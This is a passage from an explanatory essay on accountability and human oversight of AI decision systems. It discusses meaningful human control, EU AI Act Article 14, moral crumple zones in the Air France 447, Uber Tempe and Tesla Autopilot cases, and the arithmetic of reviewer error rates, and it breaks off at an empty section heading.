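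Even someone convinced that responsibility gaps exist also needs identifiable people to find out whether a particular harm falls into one. Right after an accident, an investigator can't tell whether nobody could have known about the problem or someone skipped a test. Finding out requires examining the records and questioning the people who made the decisions. If the bank had kept no log of the model's version, the electrician's refusal might have passed for an unpredictable quirk of machine learning.

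### Making the AI system itself answer

If no human deserves blame, perhaps the AI system could take responsibility. In a 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci place this among proposals meant to compensate victims when nobody can show that a human was at fault.

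Defenders of legal personhood for AI usually make a practical case that doesn't require the system to be conscious. A company has no feelings or conscience, but it can own property, sign contracts and pay damages because legislators found it useful to treat it as a person. On this view, personhood is a set of rights and duties, and the law can grant some of them without granting all. An AI system could hold insurance or its own fund, and someone it harmed could claim against that without having to work out which of a dozen suppliers had made the mistake.

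Other defenders make a moral case. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's claim that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment, and argues that there could be reasons to punish the robot. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses current theories of responsibility to work out how people can and cannot hold machines responsible.

Sparrow considered several ways to punish a machine, including docking its wages, restricting its freedom and destroying it. He argued that none would count as punishment unless the machine could really suffer. If it could, it would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. Armies would then lose their main reason for sending machines in place of people.

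The practical case avoids this problem, but an electronic person can pay only what somebody has given it. If the law makes the owner provide enough to cover any damage, the owner is paying anyway, and compulsory insurance would achieve the same without a new kind of legal person. If the law requires less, a company could assign its riskiest system to an electronic person with almost no assets and leave victims with almost nothing to claim. People already use poorly funded companies to avoid paying debts, so the comparison with companies is less reassuring than defenders suggest.

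Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. They worry that electronic personhood would draw attention away from the people who design and manage AI systems. UNESCO's Recommendation advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality. Pope Leo XIV has also stressed human responsibility for AI.

At best, an electronic person could perform only one duty of accountability, which is repair. It might compensate the electrician for a wrongly refused loan, and it might even produce a readable account of how the model arrived at the score. But it could not justify the bank's decision to let an untested update go live, because that decision was the operations manager's.

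## The case for oversight that gives people real control

It is fair to blame the bank's operations manager for the untested update because the manager had the vendor's notice and could have asked for tests before the new version went live. Without the notice, or without the power to delay the update, the manager would have a good excuse. Some philosophers and engineers argue more generally that it is fair to hold people accountable for an AI system only if they have real control over it. On this view, the two clauses of Principle 8 belong together because a bank that names someone for each phase must also give those people the information, authority and time to change what the system does.

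Oversight that gives people real control is usually called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough, because someone whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on takes part in every decision but has neither the information nor the options to control any of them.

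### Tracking and tracing

Their definition adapts a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. If a severe phobia of going outside stops someone from helping a person in the street, however good the reasons for helping, the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and so derive two conditions for controlling it.

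The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons, or the facts on which they depend, change. One program seemed to be good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The bank's tool may have failed in a similar way. The bank wants to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, but version 4.2 gave more weight to irregular deposits, which an electrician may have simply because customers pay at different times.

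The relevant reasons do not have to be the operator's. An automated car, for example, should obey traffic law even if its driver is in a hurry. The reasons also do not have to be good ones, because control makes it fair to hold someone accountable without making the outcome acceptable. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon is still under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is clearly to blame.

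The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because nobody has both kinds of understanding. The engineer who told Widder and Nafus that clients were responsible for biased translations could be in the same position as those programmers, if the clients believed the translations were reliable.

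The person who meets the condition does not have to be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Likewise, the bank's head of consumer lending can meet the condition when authorising the tool, even if they never see an application.

### Four properties that designers can check

Engineers can't easily test whether a system responds to moral reasons. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore worked out four properties that are more practical, using automated vehicles and hiring software as examples. They consider each property necessary but do not think all four together guarantee control.

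One is an explicit limit on where the system should operate. Makers of automated vehicles already specify the roads and weather their vehicles can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add moral limits, so that designers distinguish what a system can do from what it ought to do. The bank's tool can score self-employed applicants, but the bank might decide not to use it for them until somebody has tested the current version on that group.

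People and AI systems also need compatible models of the task and of each other's abilities. If a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software may each use a different definition of teamwork.

The third property is a match between responsibility, authority and ability. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. A manager with the final say over hiring has authority, but if they just sign off the software's recommendations, they may lack the knowledge to use that authority well.

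Finally, there should be explicit links between what the system does and what people decided. Anyone making a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to identify the decisions behind any outcome. In the electrician's case, the records made it possible to identify those decisions. But if the operations manager thought of the update as routine maintenance, the manager did not recognize that responsibility at the time.

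### A reviewer with two minutes per case

Suppose the bank now cuts the time for reviewing each recommended refusal from three minutes to two. The lending officer can still overturn individual refusals but cannot stop the tool. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer criteria for judging this arrangement. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

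Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer has some, and it may be enough for isolated mistakes. But if an update has changed how the tool treats every self-employed applicant, the officer can help only those in the queue. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. The officer's override would be one if the bank's software restored the original refusal overnight.

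Access to knowledge means knowing enough about the system, the risk and the effects of intervening. In two minutes the officer might compare a stated income with a payslip, but could not study two years of tax returns. Extra time would solve that problem, but the officer still wouldn't know what changed in version 4.2, because the vendor sent its notice to the operations manager.

To have self-control, the overseer must be able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. At two minutes per file, an officer would review 210 files in a seven-hour day, and few people could give the last fifty as much attention as the first fifty. If the tool is usually right, a busy officer even has good reason to give it less attention, and Sterz and colleagues note that this can become habitual carelessness.

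Having fitting intentions means aiming to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. The officer may care about treating applicants fairly, but if the bank rewards officers for closing files quickly, agreeing with the tool is the easiest way to earn the reward. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making the work motivating and satisfying to make fitting intentions more likely.

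The first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If the review fails because the officer lacks power, knowledge or a realistic chance to concentrate, that lack also excuses the officer. If the officer has all three but does not care, the review still fails, but the officer deserves blame. People seem to recognise this difference. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less connected to a crash than those who did.

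This is a matter of degree. The officer can fairly answer for overlooking an obvious error on a payslip, and can tell an investigator what was on the screen. The claim that accountability requires real control is therefore convincing for blame and punishment, but too strong for the duty to explain.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, is the most detailed legal version of this idea. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the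 system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Like Principle 8, Article 14 uses the word "enabled", but it lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The table applies this list to the lending officer, drawing on Sterz and colleagues' comparison of the list with their own conditions.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Related condition | The officer's position |
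|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Knowledge | Does not know what changed in version 4.2 |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Knowledge and self-control | May have had training, but has 210 files a day |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge | Sees a score below the cut-off, without reasons |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Causal power and self-control | Can overturn a refusal after noticing a mistake |
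| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Causal power | Cannot; the operations manager can |

The law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the bank could probably let the officer overturn refusals and leave the power to stop the tool with the operations manager. This division is sensible if officers can quickly report a suspicious pattern to the manager. Otherwise, the only person who can stop the tool does not see its mistakes.

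The strictest rule in Article 14 is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces. At least two competent people with suitable training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, even though a mistaken match in these areas could lead to somebody losing their freedom.

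Article 14 mainly concerns what the provider must make possible. The web guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires the deployer to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German engineering association, adds that the deployer must suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Neither provision sets a minimum review time, but a bank that allows its officers only two minutes per review would struggle to show that it supports them.

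Sterz and colleagues describe the list in Article 14 as a loose collection of useful items, ranging from a concrete stop button to a vague duty to enable understanding. The list covers the system's output but not its input, so it does not expressly require that the officer be able to see which bank transactions the tool used. It also has little to do with intentions, so a court could require the bank to train the officer but would find it harder to object to a bonus for speed.

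A company cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems fall under the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, human involvement does not affect the classification because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use.

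### Newer guidance and standards

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that reviewers have real authority, because they may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right. It also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

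EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a follow-up for EU institutions, turns this into questions about a particular workplace. It asks whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, are free from other tasks while reviewing, and can halt the whole system without risking reprisals when they suspect a systemic fault. The bank's officer would not meet the condition on halting the system, and a quota of 210 files would meet the workload condition only formally.

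The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, places final responsibility for a system's actions on people at the provider and at the organisation using it. It concludes that these people must therefore be able to monitor the system.

Technical standards are less settled. A draft European standard on human oversight, listed by the German standards institute DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The listing includes sections on reaction times, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias, which Article 14 mentions briefly or not at all. ISO/IEC's international *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) also went out for comment as a draft. It is for organisations of every type, whereas the European draft is mainly for those that put AI systems on the market or into service.

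### Why oversight needs someone accountable

Oversight also depends on accountability. Reviewers rarely control their own working conditions, so someone else has to pay for good oversight. If the tool recommends 1,200 refusals a week, reviewing each for two minutes takes 40 hours, or roughly one full-time officer. Ten minutes each would take 200 hours, or five officers. The head of consumer lending can ask for the money, but has little reason to if nobody will question how the bank conducted its reviews.

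Someone must also act on what reviewers find. If officers overturn a third of the tool's refusals of self-employed applicants, they help those applicants, but the tool will keep making the same mistakes. The accountable manager can change the cut-off, return to the earlier version or stop using the tool for this group. The EDPS checklist therefore recommends reporting measures such as error detection and override rates to management, and training top managers in oversight. The EDPS also regards a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of poor design, and would keep such a system out of use until the organisation fixes it.

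In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even better-informed advisers would have needed someone at Ofqual to act on their advice.

A European quality management standard meets part of this need. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists an accountability framework for managers and staff among the standard's contents. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the finished standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. A provider that follows it has to decide who is responsible for each aspect of quality management, which should make it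 harder to leave oversight unassigned.

Holding reviewers accountable can strengthen or weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they must write a report whenever they override the system, they may let a doubtful result stand. The bank could reduce this problem by asking officers for reasons when they confirm refusals as well as when they overturn them.

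### Can a company satisfy tracing on paper?

Critics can object that the tracing condition is too easy to meet, because it requires only one person, who need only be "in the position to understand" the system. The bank could try to meet it by sending the retail executive on a half-day course, providing a folder of test reports and collecting a signature. An expert at the vendor who understood the tool and felt responsible for it might even satisfy the condition for everyone, although nobody at the bank knew how the tool worked.

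Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not intend this. They want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and they doubt that military commanders would understand autonomous weapons just because official procedures required it. But their formal definition does not guarantee such people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a deliberately more demanding version, in which everyone who makes morally significant decisions about a system must demonstrate that they understand its effects, and organisations must log those decisions. A single expert is then no longer enough, though people could still log decisions they haven't thought about.

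A signature is especially weak evidence when it protects the signer. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes basing accountability on whether people can prove that they met reasonable duties of control. That is fair to careful people, but it also encourages everyone to collect proof. A better check would test whether people understand the system. Before launch, the bank's model risk manager could ask the retail executive which applicants the tool handles badly and what results would justify stopping it. For reviewers, the EDPS suggests inserting simulated errors into their work and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. An organisation can fake this evidence too, but less easily than a signature.

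### Would full control defeat the purpose of automation?

If a loan officer reassessed every application from the beginning, the bank would save little by using an AI tool. In some other settings, people cannot check each decision because the system must act within a fraction of a second. Oversight can also seem self-defeating when a company introduced the system because it expected better decisions from it than from the people who now oversee it.

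Meaningful human control does not require a person to approve each decision. Pilots normally obey an aircraft's collision-avoidance system because there is no time to deliberate, but they can override it for good reason, such as when the other aircraft's pilot is plainly ignoring the system. Designers can also help keep a system under control by changing its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated vehicle that can't safely deal with cyclists could stay under control if it had a separate lane.

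AESIA acknowledges that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding its verification and governance must be. This seems right, but it means that a company that removes reviewers must spend more on verification and governance, which reduces its savings. Where nobody could intervene in time and the harm would be serious and irreversible, even thorough testing may not justify using the system, and the company would have to give up the benefit.

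In less extreme cases, a company can direct human attention to where it is most useful. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses. The bank could similarly give officers ten minutes for applicants unlike those in its tests and leave routine cases to the tool. It would also need to review a random sample of the routine cases, because otherwise it might not notice that applicants who needed an officer's attention had been sorted as routine.

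## The argument that human oversight misplaces blame

A bank whose officers focus on unusual applicants can still tell a regulator that people oversee its scoring tool. Sceptics think such assurances can make a flawed system look acceptable and, when it fails, shift blame from the people who built, bought or approved it to the person overseeing it. If they are right, the two clauses of Principle 8 can conflict, because the person identified through the oversight clause often had little to do with the failure.

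### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, its operator can take the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash and absorbs the impact to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

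One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them and disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, while another pushed it down. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Once the nose was high enough, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, set it off again. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

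The official French report listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes this pattern partly to regulation. Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

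The pilots made a basic mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to correct it, but she argues that they got too much of the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, where the press blamed the computer. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Misplaced blame is therefore most likely soon after a well-publicised accident, when everyone can see what the operator did and few people know how the system works. Elish studied public perceptions, mostly American, of a few selected accidents, so her work can't show how common the pattern is.

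### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the automated driving system and take over if it failed. Elish notes that within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible.

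The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent 20 months on its investigation. The table gives the sequence of events from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at roughly 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
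| 5.6 to 1.2 | Keeps changing the classification, and ignores her earlier positions each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| About 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | No emergency braking | Starts to steer left |

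Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. They had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference. In a track test that recreated the crash, a standard Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber had foreseen that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk and trained its operators to expect it, but its software could not account for this possibility, so the company left the hazard to the operator.

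Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and records showed her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

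The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Herzberg, who had taken drugs that can impair judgement, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing. The NTSB mostly criticised Uber, which assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and lacked measures against complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the footage. Uber knew that operators were breaking its phone policy, because the checks it did make over about ten months caught 18 of them, nine of whom it dismissed. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

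The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so that decision fell to prosecutors. The local office had a conflict of interest because it had previously worked with Uber, and it passed the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons, and she returned the case for a decision on other charges. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job", to keep her eyes on the road.

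Vasquez does not fit Elish's description perfectly. The Air France pilots were trying to save their aircraft, whereas Vasquez had stopped doing a task that she understood and could have performed, so she deserved some blame. Uber also faced some consequences. It pulled its test cars out of Arizona, and the governor barred it from resuming tests there. But no criminal court examined its decisions to disable the Volvo's brakes, remove the second operator and leave the footage unwatched. The NTSB had published all three more than three years before the plea, so ignorance of the system's design cannot explain why only the operator was convicted of a crime.

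### A jury that divided the fault

Seven years after Herzberg's death, a federal jury in Miami blamed both a driver and a manufacturer for a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee had driven a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's system for keeping its speed, distance and lane. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, CBT News reports.

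In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, which left the larger share with McGee. The damages against Tesla came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it.

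Tesla appealed, and in July 2026, with the case still pending, several groups filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard, according to its *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If the court agreed, a carmaker could defend the absence of a safeguard by pointing out that its competitors did not have it either. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict thrown out or, failing that, punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages (about $128 million).

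Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla, partly because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. This would turn McGee into something like a crumple zone even after the jury had divided the fault, because his larger share would become a reason not to punish Tesla. The argument is weak on its own, since whether a company deserves punishment depends mainly on what the company did. The foundation also argues, more relevantly, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

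The verdict shows that a company can share the blame even when a human driver made an obvious mistake. But the case is a poor match for Tempe, because Uber employed Vasquez and set her working conditions, while McGee was driving his own car. Civil jurors can also divide fault by percentages, whereas prosecutors decide separately whether to charge each suspect and have to prove a crime. That difference alone could explain why the company shared the blame in Florida and not in Arizona.

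### Whom people blame in experiments

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), the preprint of an article published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary fatal car crashes. They changed who was driving and kept everything else the same. Some cars had a main driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

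In some crashes the main driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. Participants blamed the two about equally if both were human or both were machines, so their roles did not seem to affect how much blame they received. When a human and a machine shared the car, participants consistently blamed the machine less. This supports Elish and suggests that people may favour the machine even without slanted news coverage.

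Other crashes in the same research contradict a broad version of the crumple-zone claim. In some, the main driver was doing the right thing until the secondary driver overrode it and killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the side that had intervened, and it made almost no difference whether that was the car's user or the industry behind the machine. So people blame a machine's makers when the machine alone is at fault. The bias appears when both the human and the machine make mistakes, as happened in Tempe. The Florida verdict also fits this pattern, although jurors may have given McGee the larger share of blame simply because they thought he behaved worse.

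Blame could be more lopsided in real cases than in experiments. Awad's participants knew that both drivers had made a mistake. But in the week after Herzberg's death, the public could watch a video of Vasquez looking down and did not know about the one-second braking delay. Overseers may also judge themselves differently than outsiders do, since in the drone experiment *Don't blame me* their sense of responsibility partly depended on how much control they had.

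### Green's survey of oversight policies

The other charge against human oversight is that it makes bad systems look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial American risk-scoring tools. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The documents provide for it in three ways.

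| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant decision made "solely" by automation | 20 | The EU's data protection law | A token human reviewer is enough to avoid the rule |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's rule that a human make final decisions with a high impact | People often override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual aids, such as explanations, do not reliably help |

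Green first argues that most research suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green's second criticism is that the policies still reassure the public and legislators, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

The clearest example is a 2016 case in Wisconsin about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consider the scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If the court thought COMPAS too unreliable to use without a judge's oversight, it needed evidence that judges could catch its errors, and it had very little.

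Oversight also lets agencies and vendors claim credit for a system and disown its mistakes. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed careless detective work and disciplined those involved. He also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible for the arrest than the detectives, who could have investigated more carefully but had not chosen the system.

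### Justifying the system before using it

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. The institution would have to justify the system before using it. Green would not remove the reviewers or ban all government algorithms. The proposed oversight has two stages.

In the first, the agency writes a report explaining why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions mostly by itself, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of judgement. In mixed cases, people would keep making the decision without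 the algorithm unless research showed that it helped them decide better.

The report must also contain evidence that the proposed reviewers can do their job. Green suggests testing the arrangement first on members of the public, because this is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. An agency that goes ahead should keep tracking when staff override the algorithm, partly to check for racial disparities.

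The second stage is public approval. A city department might need a vote of the council, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already do before they use surveillance technology. A national agency might publish its report, take comments and explain how it responded to them. Senior officials would then be on record supporting the system before anything went wrong, which would make it harder to blame a caseworker later. This is close to the role of the person who authorises a system under the Australian guidance, except that outsiders can also refuse the system. Public approval would be slow and expensive, and a council could still approve a bad system.

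### Bad design or a bad idea?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these cases show only what happens when organisations design oversight badly. Uber gave one person a monotonous task, removed her colleague and did not check on her. After the crash, it went back to two operators, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that send an alert when an operator looks away for several seconds. It also left the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problems. On this view, Uber deserves more of the blame because it could have provided effective oversight and chose not to.

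Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says how much is an open question. For instance, asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's recommendation has worked in some studies. But Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem. When an algorithm usually predicts better than staff do, it is harder for them to spot its mistakes than to make the predictions themselves. Policies also require both consistency and flexibility without specifying which takes priority. Even perfect reviewers would only make an unjust system run more smoothly. If someone objects to police facial recognition as mass surveillance, for example, having officers catch every false match would not address the objection.

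This last objection does not depend on how well people perform, so no experiment on reviewers can settle it. The rest of the disagreement is easier to test. If reviewers miss errors because oversight is badly designed, those with enough time, information and authority should catch far more errors than those without, and keep doing so after months of routine work. If they miss errors because of the task itself, mistakes should persist even in well-designed arrangements. Google's car project acted on the second explanation. According to Elish, it changed direction after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human driver in an emergency.

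Who gets blamed needs to be tested separately, because a company could improve its oversight and still let the overseer take the blame. If design failure is the right diagnosis, and institutions recognise it, designers and managers should face consequences in cases where investigators have documented both the company's failings and the operator's mistake. The evidence so far is mixed. The Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible, but Arizona's prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber.

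In practice, the two diagnoses differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. A defender of oversight would let the bank use its scoring tool with human reviewers unless someone showed that the reviews were failing. Applied to the bank, Green's approach would require it to show beforehand that the reviews work, for example by planting wrongful refusals among the files in a trial. If officers with ten minutes per file and full information still missed most of the planted refusals, the bank would have to justify the tool by the tool's own accuracy or not use it.

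## Whether human overseers catch errors

A trial with planted wrongful refusals would show how many the bank's officers catch. The bank should also count the correct refusals they overturn, because reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. When a system is usually right, mistaken reversals can easily outnumber corrections.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 (2%) wrong. Reviewers check every decision and correct 80 (40%) of the errors, leaving 120. They also wrongly reverse 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 294 new errors. After review, there are 120 + 294 = 414 errors, more than double the original number.

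These reviewers are about 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. But they see 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so they still do harm by reversing more right decisions than wrong ones.

To state the condition generally, let p be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct decisions that they reverse. Review removes p × c errors per decision and adds (1 − p) × f. It therefore reduces errors only if:

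p × c > (1 − p) × f

In the example, p × c is 0.008 and (1 − p) × f is 0.0294. The table shows what happens to 10,000 decisions when one of the numbers changes.

| System's error rate (p) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct decisions reversed (f) | Errors without review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 3% | 200 | 414 |
| 2% | 100% | 3% | 200 | 294 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.5% | 200 | 169 |
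| 10% | 40% | 3% | 1,000 | 870 |

Even reviewers who caught every error would make this system worse if they kept reversing 3% of its correct decisions. The original reviewers reduce total errors only when a system is wrong more than about 7% of the time, so they would help with one that was wrong 10% of the time. If the vendor then cut that error rate to 2%, the same reviewers, working the same way, would add more errors than they fixed.

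An organisation can also raise p by choosing which cases people review. Suppose the bank can pick out 1,000 unusual applications that contain 120 of the 200 errors. If the same reviewers saw only those applications, they would correct 48 errors and introduce about 26 new ones, reducing the total to about 178.

The condition counts all errors equally, but often some are more serious than others. A hospital might accept many false alarms to find one missed cancer. At the bank, an officer who overturns a correct refusal lends money to someone unlikely to repay it, which can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. Anyone running a trial should decide beforehand how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

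### What the experiments have found

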